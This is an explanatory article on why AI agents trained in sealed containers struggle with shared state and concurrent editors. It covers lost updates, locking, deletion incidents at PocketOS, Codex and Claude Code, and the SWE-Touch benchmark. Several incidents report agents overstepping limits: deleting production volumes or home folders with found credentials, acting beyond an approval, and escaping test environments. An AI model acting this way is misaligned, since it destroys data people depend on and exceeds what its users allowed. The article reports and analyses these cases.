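# Shared state, concurrency and other actors missing from the training of AI agents

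## What an isolated training container leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It reads a file, runs a command or calls a web service, then uses the result to choose what to do next. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt runs in its own copy of a small software environment, where the agent is the only actor, and the training system deletes the copy afterwards.

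Outside training, an agent rarely works alone. A programmer may be editing the same project, a second agent may have started on the next task, a scheduled job may rewrite a table overnight, and customers may be using the service that the agent is about to restart. An actor is anyone or anything that can change the state the agent works on. Shared state is any files, data or services that more than one actor reads or changes. Database researchers have been studying the problems caused by shared state since the 1970s, but agents encounter them after training in which such problems mostly could not occur.

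### One episode, from reset to deletion

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a fixed starting state to a score. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds each task for a coding agent from a problem statement, a prepared repository and a verifier, a program that checks whether the final state solves the problem.

A repository contains a project's files and the history of their changes, usually kept with the version control tool git. Each saved set of changes is a commit. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets two people work on the same project without seeing each other's unfinished edits. A merge combines two branches.

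The episode begins with a reset, in which the training system picks a task, sets up the starting state and gives the agent its first observation (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, 2026). For a coding task, the system creates a container, an isolated software environment that holds a copy of the repository and the tools to run it. The agent then searches the code, edits files, installs packages and runs tests, and its changes persist from one command to the next. When the agent stops or reaches a limit, the verifier runs and its result becomes the reward. In LEGO-RL, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm learns from the rollout, which is the record of what the agent did and observed. The container has no further use. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's training platform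 reclaims even the containers that nobody stopped, once their time limit runs out.

Preparing the copy can cut its ties to other people. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which reports an experiment rather than a training run, tested agents that set up software. It replaced each repository's history with a single neutral commit and removed the remote, the link to the server copy through which colleagues exchange their work. It then tested the agent's result in a fresh container. Du and colleagues hide the history during an episode as one defence against agents that find shortcuts to the reward. Such steps make the score more trustworthy, but they also remove the evidence of who wrote which line and what a colleague changed that morning.

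Agents that use business software train in much the same way, with a database in place of the repository. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write programs that imitate such systems, fill each one with starting data, devise tasks that fit the data and write checks on the final state. The reward is the share of checks passed. This produced 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios. In one of the two modes, a simulated user gives the agent details of the task in conversation, but only the agent's tool calls change the data. The reinforcement learning stage used the other mode, which has no simulated user.

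### Why nobody else is in the container

A common way to train an agent from scores is to run several attempts at one task and compare each attempt's score with the others. In the simplest form, given in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts from the same initial state. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The two successes each get an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25, so the algorithm reinforces what the agent did in the successes.

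The comparison assumes that all eight attempts faced the same problem. If a colleague saved a faulty change halfway through one attempt and the tests failed because of it, the algorithm would mark down everything the agent did in that attempt, including the good parts. Du and colleagues guard against a similar error by giving zero weight to attempts that fail because the infrastructure broke. They also pack the software that the tests need into the container, so that the score does not depend on what an external server delivers that day.

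Separate copies are also easy to run in bulk, because environments that share no working state don't need to be coordinated. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), each model update uses 16 tasks with 8 attempts each, so 128 environments run side by side. Huang and colleagues report about 3 million environments a day on one unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 380,000 running at once.

Real systems lack these conveniences. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites their cost, safety risks and privacy problems, and the impossibility of running the same situation twice. The position paper *Grounded Scaling* (2026) treats unpredictable environments as a main obstacle for agents in general, because web pages and services that change between runs can derail a long plan. It names two solutions, which are to make environments more predictable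 or to build agents that tolerate unpredictability. Training in sealed containers takes the first approach, so agents get little practice in coping with unpredictability.

Every attempt can start from the same state even in a world with other actors, since a script can make the same interruption at the same point each time. Test environments such as Gaia2 and TheAgentCompany contain simulated colleagues or events that the agent did not cause. Still, Li and colleagues find that most existing frameworks handle only a single agent.

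### The world between two steps

The mathematical model behind this training describes the world by a state s, which is everything true of the container at one moment. P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Li and colleagues define a single-agent environment by this formula, in which only the agent's action changes the state. While the agent does nothing, the files don't change unless a program it started is still running.

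With N actors, the probability of the next state depends on the current state and every actor's action, written P(s'|s,a1,…,aN). The agent chooses only its own action and may never see the others. It can return to a file and find that someone else has changed it since its last step.

If the other actors behave with fixed probabilities in each state, averaging over their possible actions again gives a formula of the type P(s'|s,a), which treats colleagues as a source of chance. Ordinary training algorithms could therefore run with other people in the container. But a model learns only from events that occur in its episodes, and in a sealed container no colleague ever edits a file. Fixed probabilities also describe people only roughly, because people remember what the agent did earlier and change their plans in response.

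The formula with N actions is also incomplete, because it treats everyone as moving in step. In practice an agent may reason for minutes between a read and a write while others act several times. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested how a model trained in games that wait for its move performs in games that don't. They trained a small language model on the arcade games Frogger and Snake. In the real-time versions, the game advanced after a set amount of generated text, whether or not the model had chosen a move. The model trained on waiting games lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed. A model trained on real-time games, which received new states while it was reasoning and practised at rising speeds, lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on an unfamiliar one.

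Results from two arcade games are weak evidence about office work. Schneider and colleagues themselves count coding among the areas where training works well in an environment that pauses between the agent's actions, because code doesn't change unless someone edits it. In an isolated container only the agent can edit the code, but a colleague with the same files open can change them while the agent is working.

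Compared with an ordinary workplace, the container lacks:

- State with an owner. Every file is the agent's to change, often with full administrator rights, and nobody will come looking for the one it deleted.
- Simultaneous writers. A file that the agent read an hour ago still has the same contents unless the agent, or a program it ran, changed them.
- Users of a running service. The agent can restart a test server ten times in a row without cutting anyone off.
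- Consequences that outlast the episode. Deleting the container undoes every mistake made inside it. A payment to a real customer stays made, and the most one can do is compensate for it by a later action, such as a refund.

The reward leaves out the same things unless someone designs it to include them. Under a score like EnvScaler's, an agent that deletes a record for no reason loses points only if one of the checks covers that record.

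### Two writers and one settings file

Two careful actors can undo each other's work. Suppose a settings file has two lines, "timeout = 30" and "retries = 3". A user wants a timeout of 60, and the agent's task is to raise the retries to 5. Both save by rewriting the whole file, as many editors and tools do.

1. At 10:00 the agent reads the file: timeout 30, retries 3.
2. At 10:01 the user opens the file and sees the same values.
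3. At 10:02 the user changes the timeout to 60 and saves. The file now holds 60 and 3, while the agent's copy still holds 30 and 3.
4. At 10:04 the agent finishes reasoning, sets the retries to 5 in its copy and saves. The file now holds 30 and 5.
5. At 10:05 the agent checks the file, finds 5 retries as requested and reports success.

The file should hold 60 and 5. From step 3 on, the agent relied on a stale read, which is information that was true when the agent read it but that another actor has since changed. In step 4 this led to a lost update, as the agent unknowingly overwrote the user's change. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines a lost update by the same order of events, in which one party reads, another writes, and the first then writes based on its old reading. In the paper's example, two parties read 100. One adds 20 and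 stores 120, then the other adds 30 and stores 130, so the 20 is lost. No error appears, and as MDN's *HTTP conditional requests*, a guide for web developers, points out, the slowest writer's version is kept and the others are not told that theirs were overwritten.

Language models are prone to relying on outdated information. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, the running text on which it bases each next step. If the source later changes, the agent keeps treating the old value as current until it reads the source again or something notifies it.

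A stale read can do damage even when no agent overwrites another's work. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that run services together. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version, and another had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, geo. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The second read geo's version at 4.5 seconds, before the repair, and built the copy from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy kept the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the correct version.

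A lock, which reserves a file or task for one actor and makes the others wait, would have preserved the user's change to the timeout. The agent would lock the settings file before reading it at 10:00 and release it after saving at 10:04. The user, who wanted to start at 10:01, would wait until the release, then read 30 and 5, change the timeout and save 60 and 5. The lock has to cover the reading as well as the writing. If the agent locked the file only while saving at 10:04, it would still write its old copy over the user's change.

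Optimistic concurrency control achieves the same result without making actors wait for locks. The system rejects a write if its target has changed since the actor read it. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) divides the work into a read phase on private copies, a validation phase and, if validation succeeds, a write phase. Suppose the agent and the user both read version 7 of the settings file. The user saves first, creating version 8. When the agent asks to replace version 7 at 10:04, the system finds version 8 and refuses. The agent reads the file again, sees 60 and 3, changes only the retries, from 3 to 5, and saves the file as version 9. The system must compare the versions and write the file in one indivisible step, or another change could happen in between. Web servers can offer the same protection. MDN describes a request that carries a label for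 the version it is based on, and an error code for when that label no longer matches.

Which method is more efficient depends on how often actors collide and how much work a collision wastes. Kung and Robinson argued that locks are often unnecessary, since two processes that each pick one of n objects at random collide only about once in n transactions. That argument is weaker for agents, because they read widely and work slowly. On ten tasks chosen for frequent conflicts, Lyu and colleagues found that agents using locks finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. The agents using locks deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each holding something the other needed. Optimistic control was slower than taking turns (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as much generated and processed text, because a rejected agent had to restart its whole task. With no control, only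 13% of trials ended correctly. Lyu and colleagues were promoting a third method of their own, and both classical methods would have done better on tasks with fewer conflicts.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) favours locks when a wasted model call is worse than a missed contribution. But in its design, an agent that fails to get the lock drops the operation instead of waiting. In the settings file, one of the two changes would then not be made, although the system would at least detect the failure.

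### A clean merge and a broken program

Programmers usually avoid overwriting each other's work by using separate branches, and a team can also give each agent its own worktree, a separate working directory linked to the same repository. Conflicts then appear only at the merge. If the user has set the timeout to 60 on one branch and the agent has set it to 45 on another, git has no basis for choosing between them, so it pauses the merge until someone resolves the conflict. This is called a textual conflict because both branches changed the same lines.

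Git does not detect other conflicts. Suppose a shop's program has a function called `total_price`. On one branch, the user renames it to `order_total` and updates its four callers. On another branch, the agent adds a file for printing invoices that calls `total_price`. The tests pass on both branches. The edits touch different lines in different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict. The merged program then fails the first time someone prints an invoice, because the new file calls the function by its old name.

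This is a semantic conflict, in which git combines the edits cleanly but together they break the program. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a close variant, in which one agent writes code for a function while another changes the inputs that the function expects. Running the tests again after the merge will catch the renamed function if some test prints an invoice. But if the user had kept the name and switched the result from euros to cents, the invoices would still print and the tests could pass, even though every total would be a hundred times too high.

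Liu and colleagues try to catch such cases earlier by putting all agents in one shared workspace and extending the version check to every file an agent has read. If the agent had read the file that defines `total_price` and the user had since renamed the function there, the system would reject the new invoice file and show the agent what had changed. But if the user searches for all calls first, the agent then adds its file, and the user saves the renamed function last, none of the files the user read has changed, so the check passes and the program breaks. Berenson and colleagues call the database form of this a phantom, an item that appears after someone has searched for all items of its kind. The repair missed the trial copy of geo in the same way.

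## Agents that deleted files and databases other people needed

A single agent can delete data that other people depend on, even while those people are offline, whereas a lost update requires two actors to write at about the same time. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database. Developers reported a series of similar accidents in 2026, some in enough detail to follow the agent's steps.

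The agents in these cases made different errors. An agent can mistake live state for disposable state, for example by treating a company's working database as a test copy. It can mistake another person's state for its own. It can also correctly identify a disposable copy but overlook a link from the copy to the original.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software with which car rental companies manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting provider Railway stored its database on a volume, which is a virtual disk. Like many companies, PocketOS had a production environment, which its customers used, and a staging environment for trying out changes. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April:

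1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail was not the one the system expected.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program's requests, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
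4. It sent Railway a single web request with the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

The agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that a chatbot's report about itself can mislead. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question. The deletion request is firmer evidence, since Crane and Railway quote the same command.

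The rental companies had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers piece together bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of the newer customers no longer had an account with PocketOS, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

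Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Two days later, Abdelwahab confirmed this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and corrected Crane's claim that the backups vanished with the volume because Railway kept them on the same disk. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

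Press accounts differ on how the agent got its access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the agent as having been allowed to work with production-level access. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found a token on its own, and Abdelwahab adds that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the account. Some reports also confuse the companies' roles. Mallett (2026), for example, writes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic supplied only the model.

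### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the jobs went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One job was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project used for testing. The most detailed account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post.

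The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. This was reasonable, since the old copy was there to be replaced. But the copy contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows folders that hold no files of their own and point to other folders on the disk. Most programs treat a junction as an ordinary folder.

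Suppose the mirror has a folder `prices` that is a junction to the folder `prices` in the real project. Then `mirror\prices\2019.csv` and `project\prices\2019.csv` are two names for one file. Deleting the junction would remove only the pointer. The agent's script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and deleted the files in the real project. It reached each file through a path that began with the mirror's folder, so each deletion looked correct from the path alone.

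The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer concluded that the other 48,218, or 87% of the total, were his live files. The script deleted more than 450 live files a second, too fast for anyone watching the screen to have saved much. By the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, the script had finished.

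The deletions also reached the `.git` folder, which holds the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* mentions that the developer has since deleted his post. The mechanism is plausible because any script that follows junctions would do the same.

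### Disposable, one's own, or linked to something else

The agent at PocketOS mistook live state for disposable state, and a database accident in July 2026 is a simpler example of the same error. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are scripted changes such as adding a table. To work out what a series of migrations produces, Prisma can empty a scratch database, called a "shadow" database, and replay the migrations there.

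The agent ran the command `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the address of the live database as that of the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding the structure from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews, likes and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer could restore most of the information from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild and refill the site. A filter that searched the agent's commands for words like "delete" or "drop" would not have caught this command.

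An agent can also know that something is live and be wrong about whose it is. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from OpenAI's internal use in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it treated the approval as covering any three machines. It chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted the workspaces, which may have contained unsaved work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from early 2026 in which the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and allowed it to remove only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. OpenAI (in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*) and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents left test environments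 and reached other organisations' systems.

The deletion of the 48,000 files is the clearest case of an overlooked link. The agent was right that the mirror was disposable, and the developer would probably have agreed if it had asked for permission to delete the old copy. Checking where each path actually led would have helped.

A name can also form such a link. `$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, and it normally holds the location of the user's personal folder. In July 2026, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that most of these deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox to restrict which files it could change and no automatic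 review of its commands (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as the location of a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen, for instance, if the new value applies to only one command. The next command, meant to clear the temporary folder, then uses the old value and clears the user's home folder instead.

Sottiaux's explanation does not fit every report from that month. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, and Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* attributes the loss to destructive tests that the model ran unprompted.

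OpenAI changed both the tool and the model's training. Vaughan describes a 16 July update that made Codex recognise and block more forms of the forced-deletion command. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists later measures: an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Reports of damage have continued with newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* (November 2026), Codex user lasertiger put the cost of one accident with GPT-6 Sol at more than $10,000.

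Anthropic's models have made similar mistakes with names. Docker reports that in November 2025 Claude Code accidentally created a folder called `~`. On Mac and Linux, `~` also means the user's home folder, so when the agent tried to remove the new folder by name, it deleted the home folder instead. In August 2026 Claude deleted a 700-gigabyte home folder after a collision between variables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

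### The dispute over blame

Crane held Railway and Cursor responsible, and put off the question of the model's share of the blame. His main complaints about Railway were that one request could permanently destroy a volume, and that a token created for web domains could authorise that request. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the older interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Abdelwahab disputed Crane's claim that tokens could not be restricted, since narrower ones existed, but admitted that Railway had not made this option obvious. He also pointed out that the system had treated the agent's request like any other authorised request from a program.

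Railway's design had caused trouble before. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

Others blamed the users. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked Railway about its plans, and another customer answered that people who don't leave a production key in a random file should be fine. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production code. Reddit users criticised the developer of the stock-options software for having no remote backup. How fair this criticism is depends on what the user could have known. The developer in the July accident chose to connect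 the agent to his live database, and Codex users had to switch on full access. Crane did leave a token where the agent could find it, but he says he had no warning that the token could delete a volume.

Crane accused Cursor of advertising protection against destructive commands while in practice relying on written instructions, which a model can ignore. The instruction the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, it does not cover deleting a volume, which is not a git command.

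Vaughan also thinks that containing the damage is the tool's job. He found no report of a deletion by GPT-5.6 while Codex's sandbox or approval prompts were active. But a second model that reviews the agent's commands is a weaker protection than a sandbox. Vaughan recounts an April 2026 case in which the agent judged a rewrite in another programming language complete enough to delete the old code, and Codex's automatic reviewer let it delete the user's entire project. The reviewer could not tell from the command alone whether the old code was still needed.

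*OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took the deletions as a reminder that current AI cannot be trusted. OpenAI's tests of coding agents provide some evidence that the choice of model matters. GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a narrower token, a delayed deletion or a more careful agent would each have prevented the loss at PocketOS. A delay works whatever the agent believes, and it also protects people from their own mistakes, but it covers only some kinds of deletion. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that they had lost data through a command inside the database, which left the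 volume in place. The answer on the forum was that Railway could do nothing without backups that the customer had made or switched on.

### How often this happens, and whether training is the cause

Nobody can work out a rate of deletions from these stories, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without damage. Ten deletions would be an alarming record over ten thousand sessions and a very good one over a hundred million. The stories that spread are also unusual. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, while people don't post about migrations that work. But some companies surely keep quiet about their losses. OpenAI has measured how often its models act destructively, but in simulated tasks.

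The accidents look like what one would expect from agents trained in isolated containers, where no file has another owner. A token found in a file there belongs to nobody, and a link out of a test copy leads at worst to another part of the same container. An agent could learn from this that deleting things is an easy way to get past an obstacle.

But people make the same mistakes, so training in containers may not be the cause. Vaughan calls the `$HOME` error a decades-old fault in command scripts that an agent merely commits faster. Broad permissions and missing backups explain much of the damage, whatever led the agent to act as it did. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 doesn't establish the cause either, since the two models differ in many ways besides their training environments. OpenAI's decision to add reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour suggests that the company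 expects training to help, but training could help whatever caused the behaviour. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, include other people's files and edits for only one copy, and compare what each deletes.

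## SWE-Touch: a user edits the code while the agent works

Programmers often change code themselves during a session with a coding agent. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed this dataset and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions.

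Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the code that the developer committed. The user wrote all of it in 25.0% of sessions, both contributed in 33.9%, and the agent wrote more than 99% in the other 41.1%. The 59.0% probably combines the first two groups, so it would include sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code. In those sessions the agent helped by explaining code, finding bugs or running git commands, though it could still rely on an outdated read of a file. The logging tool determines authorship at the commit, so it can't show whether the agent was working when the user typed a line. The sample also consists of early adopters, and the share of sessions in which the agent writes nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Simultaneous editing surely happens, but nobody has measured how often.

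### How editing tools lose a user's change

A tool that replaces whole files can cause a lost update like the one in the settings file, where the agent's old copy wiped out the new timeout. Smaller edits carry less risk, but they can also be out of date. A diff lists lines to remove and lines to insert. If the model wrote the diff for an earlier version of the file, applying it late can bring back code that somebody has since replaced. A bug report for the editor VS Code describes how the assistant Copilot corrupted a file by applying old edits that later ones in the conversation had superseded. VS Code also has an open request for a strict mode to stop simultaneous agent edits from corrupting files.

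Unsaved work causes a different problem. An editor keeps an open file in a memory buffer and writes the user's changes to disk only when they save, so an agent that reads from the disk sees the old version. If the agent then writes to the disk and the user saves the buffer, the save can overwrite the agent's change. In *Agent edits should sync with the open editor buffer*, a user of the editor Cursor traces five earlier forum threads to this cause. The user wants Cursor to send the agent's edits through the buffer whenever a file is open, or at least to save the buffer first or show a warning.

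The editor Zed refuses such edits. In version 0.220.5, the code in *edit_file_tool.rs* first checks for unsaved changes. If it finds any, it rejects the edit and tells the agent to ask the user whether to keep or discard them. Otherwise, it compares the file's modification time with the one recorded when the agent last read the file. If the two differ, it rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. This is optimistic concurrency control, with the modification time as the version number. The check is deliberately cautious, so even a change to the computer's clock can cause a rejection.

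The timing of the check also matters. Zed's function compares the times before a language model writes the edit, but not again before saving. The blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes two checks in Claude Code, one before the tool asks the user for permission and one immediately before the write, with no pause in which another change could occur. Without the second check, the tool could overwrite something the user changed while the permission dialog was open.

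Claude Code's rule has become less strict. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 rejected every edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent read it. The Edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another, and it now accepts a changed file if the old text still matches unambiguously. In the settings file, suppose the agent tries to replace "retries = 3" with "retries = 5". An older version would have refused because the user had changed the timeout. The current version makes the edit, keeps the user's timeout of 60, and tells the agent that the file contains other changes.

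Exact matching stops the agent from overwriting text that the user has changed, but it does not check whether an edit is consistent with the user's changes elsewhere. If the user has switched a function at the top of a file from euros to cents, the tool would still accept an edit further down that calculates in euros. The agent gets the note about other changes only after the edit. Anthropic also allows newer models to overwrite a whole file that they have not read in the session, if reading it would not require the user's permission. The checks are part of the editing tools, so an agent that rewrites a file with a shell command bypasses them.

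A rejected edit makes the agent read the file again. The agent must then decide what to do with the user's change, which is the harder part if the change conflicts with its task.

### How SWE-Touch creates a conflict

In SWE-Touch, a test framework that Tan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, a simulated user changes the code while the agent is repairing it. The main experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each task includes a reference repair, tests that fail at first and must pass after the repair, and tests that must keep passing.

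About half the tasks concern Django, a framework for building websites. In one task, a function renames a record on a site with several databases, but saves the new name to the default database instead of the intended one. The correct fix specifies the intended database in the save command.

SWE-Touch finds the code that matters for a task by comparing runs by three models from different companies: GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7. A program lists the lines that each model read and edited, then keeps those that the runs have in common. It gives priority to edited lines over lines that were only read, and to program code over tests. This works even if the models don't solve the task. The location came from edits in 174 tasks, from reading in 24 and, as a fallback, from the reference repair in the other two.

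A separate agent, based on GPT 5.5, then writes the user's edit. It receives the issue, the selected code, the reference repair and the tests. It is instructed to write a small change that a confident developer with a mistaken belief might make, without syntax errors or obvious sabotage. The edits change 7.0 lines on average, about half as many as the reference repairs. In the Django task, the simulated user makes the function stop early for every database except the default one, and wrongly explains in a comment that a later step will handle the others.

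Next, the agent that wrote the edit runs the tests on three versions of the project:

1. With the user's edit alone, the tests must fail, so that the edit doesn't solve the task.
2. With the reference repair alone, they must pass.
3. With both, they must fail again.

The third condition forces the agent to deal with the user's code. In the Django task, an agent can correct the save command and still fail, because the function stops before reaching it. Of the 200 tasks, 192 received an edit, but only 150 of these edits passed all three checks. In the other 42, the reference repair could no longer be applied to the changed file, so there was no combined version to test. Tan and colleagues kept these 42 edits because the agent never sees the reference repair. In the remaining eight tasks, the user only sends messages.

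When the agent reads or changes lines that overlap with the user's edit, the system tries to apply the edit, and GPT-4o, playing the user, adds a message. This happens up to three times in a run, with the same edit each time. The first message asks the agent to continue from the edit, the second is firmer, and the third insists that the agent stop undoing the user's work. In 82% of the runs with a user, the edit changed the files all three times, and in 6.4% it never did.

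Nine models attempted every task three times alone and three times with the user, under a limit of 100 steps. They worked only through shell commands, so no editing tool checked whether a file had changed since they last read it.

### How much the models lost

The success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, and every model did worse with the user than alone.

| Model | Alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points, before rounding | Rank alone | Rank with edits |
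|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 3 | 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 6 | 7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 8 | 6 |
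| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 9 | 9 |

The two best models' scores fell by about as much as one model's score varies between repeated runs. The ranking below them changed a lot. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max scored almost the same when they worked alone, but Qwen led by more than seven points when the user made edits. A mid-ranking model's solo score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a user's changes.

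With the user present, the nine models together failed 215 tasks that they had solved alone and solved 71 that they had not, where solving a task means succeeding in most runs. Chance accounts for some of these changes. Seven of the nine models also used more steps and processed more text with the user present. Claude Opus 4.8 processed 38% more text.

Tan and colleagues also examined the 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the connected code. GPT 5.5 labelled the runs twice, independently, and the two sets of labels agreed in 93.9% of cases.

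The 63.3% figure covers only failed runs. In a separate sample of 90 runs, about half of which succeeded, agents acted against the user's last edit in 64, and 18 of those 64 still failed.

GLM 5.1's run on the Django task is a typical case of keeping the conflicting code. The model found the faulty save command, added the missing database and ran some tests, but left the user's early exit in place above the command. On another task, Kimi K2.6 looked at the user's edit, ran one test command and finished without changing any code.

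Claude Opus 4.8 failed differently, keeping the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its examined failures and more often replacing it with a wrong version of its own. In one run it mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in an agent's input to take control of the agent. It ignored the messages and wrote the correct repair, but it never removed the user's code, which by the end appeared in the file three times. A real user would be unlikely to paste the same block three times, so some of the difficulty is artificial. Repetition can't explain all of it, though, because in a single-run comparison MiniMax M2.7 lost 12.0 points whether there was one edit or three.

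SWE-bench Verified consists of fairly short repairs. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, where the reference repairs change an average of 361 and 730 lines, respectively. They introduced a different edit at each of three fixed points, spaced according to how many commands the same model had used when working alone. The average success rate fell by 4.9 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE.

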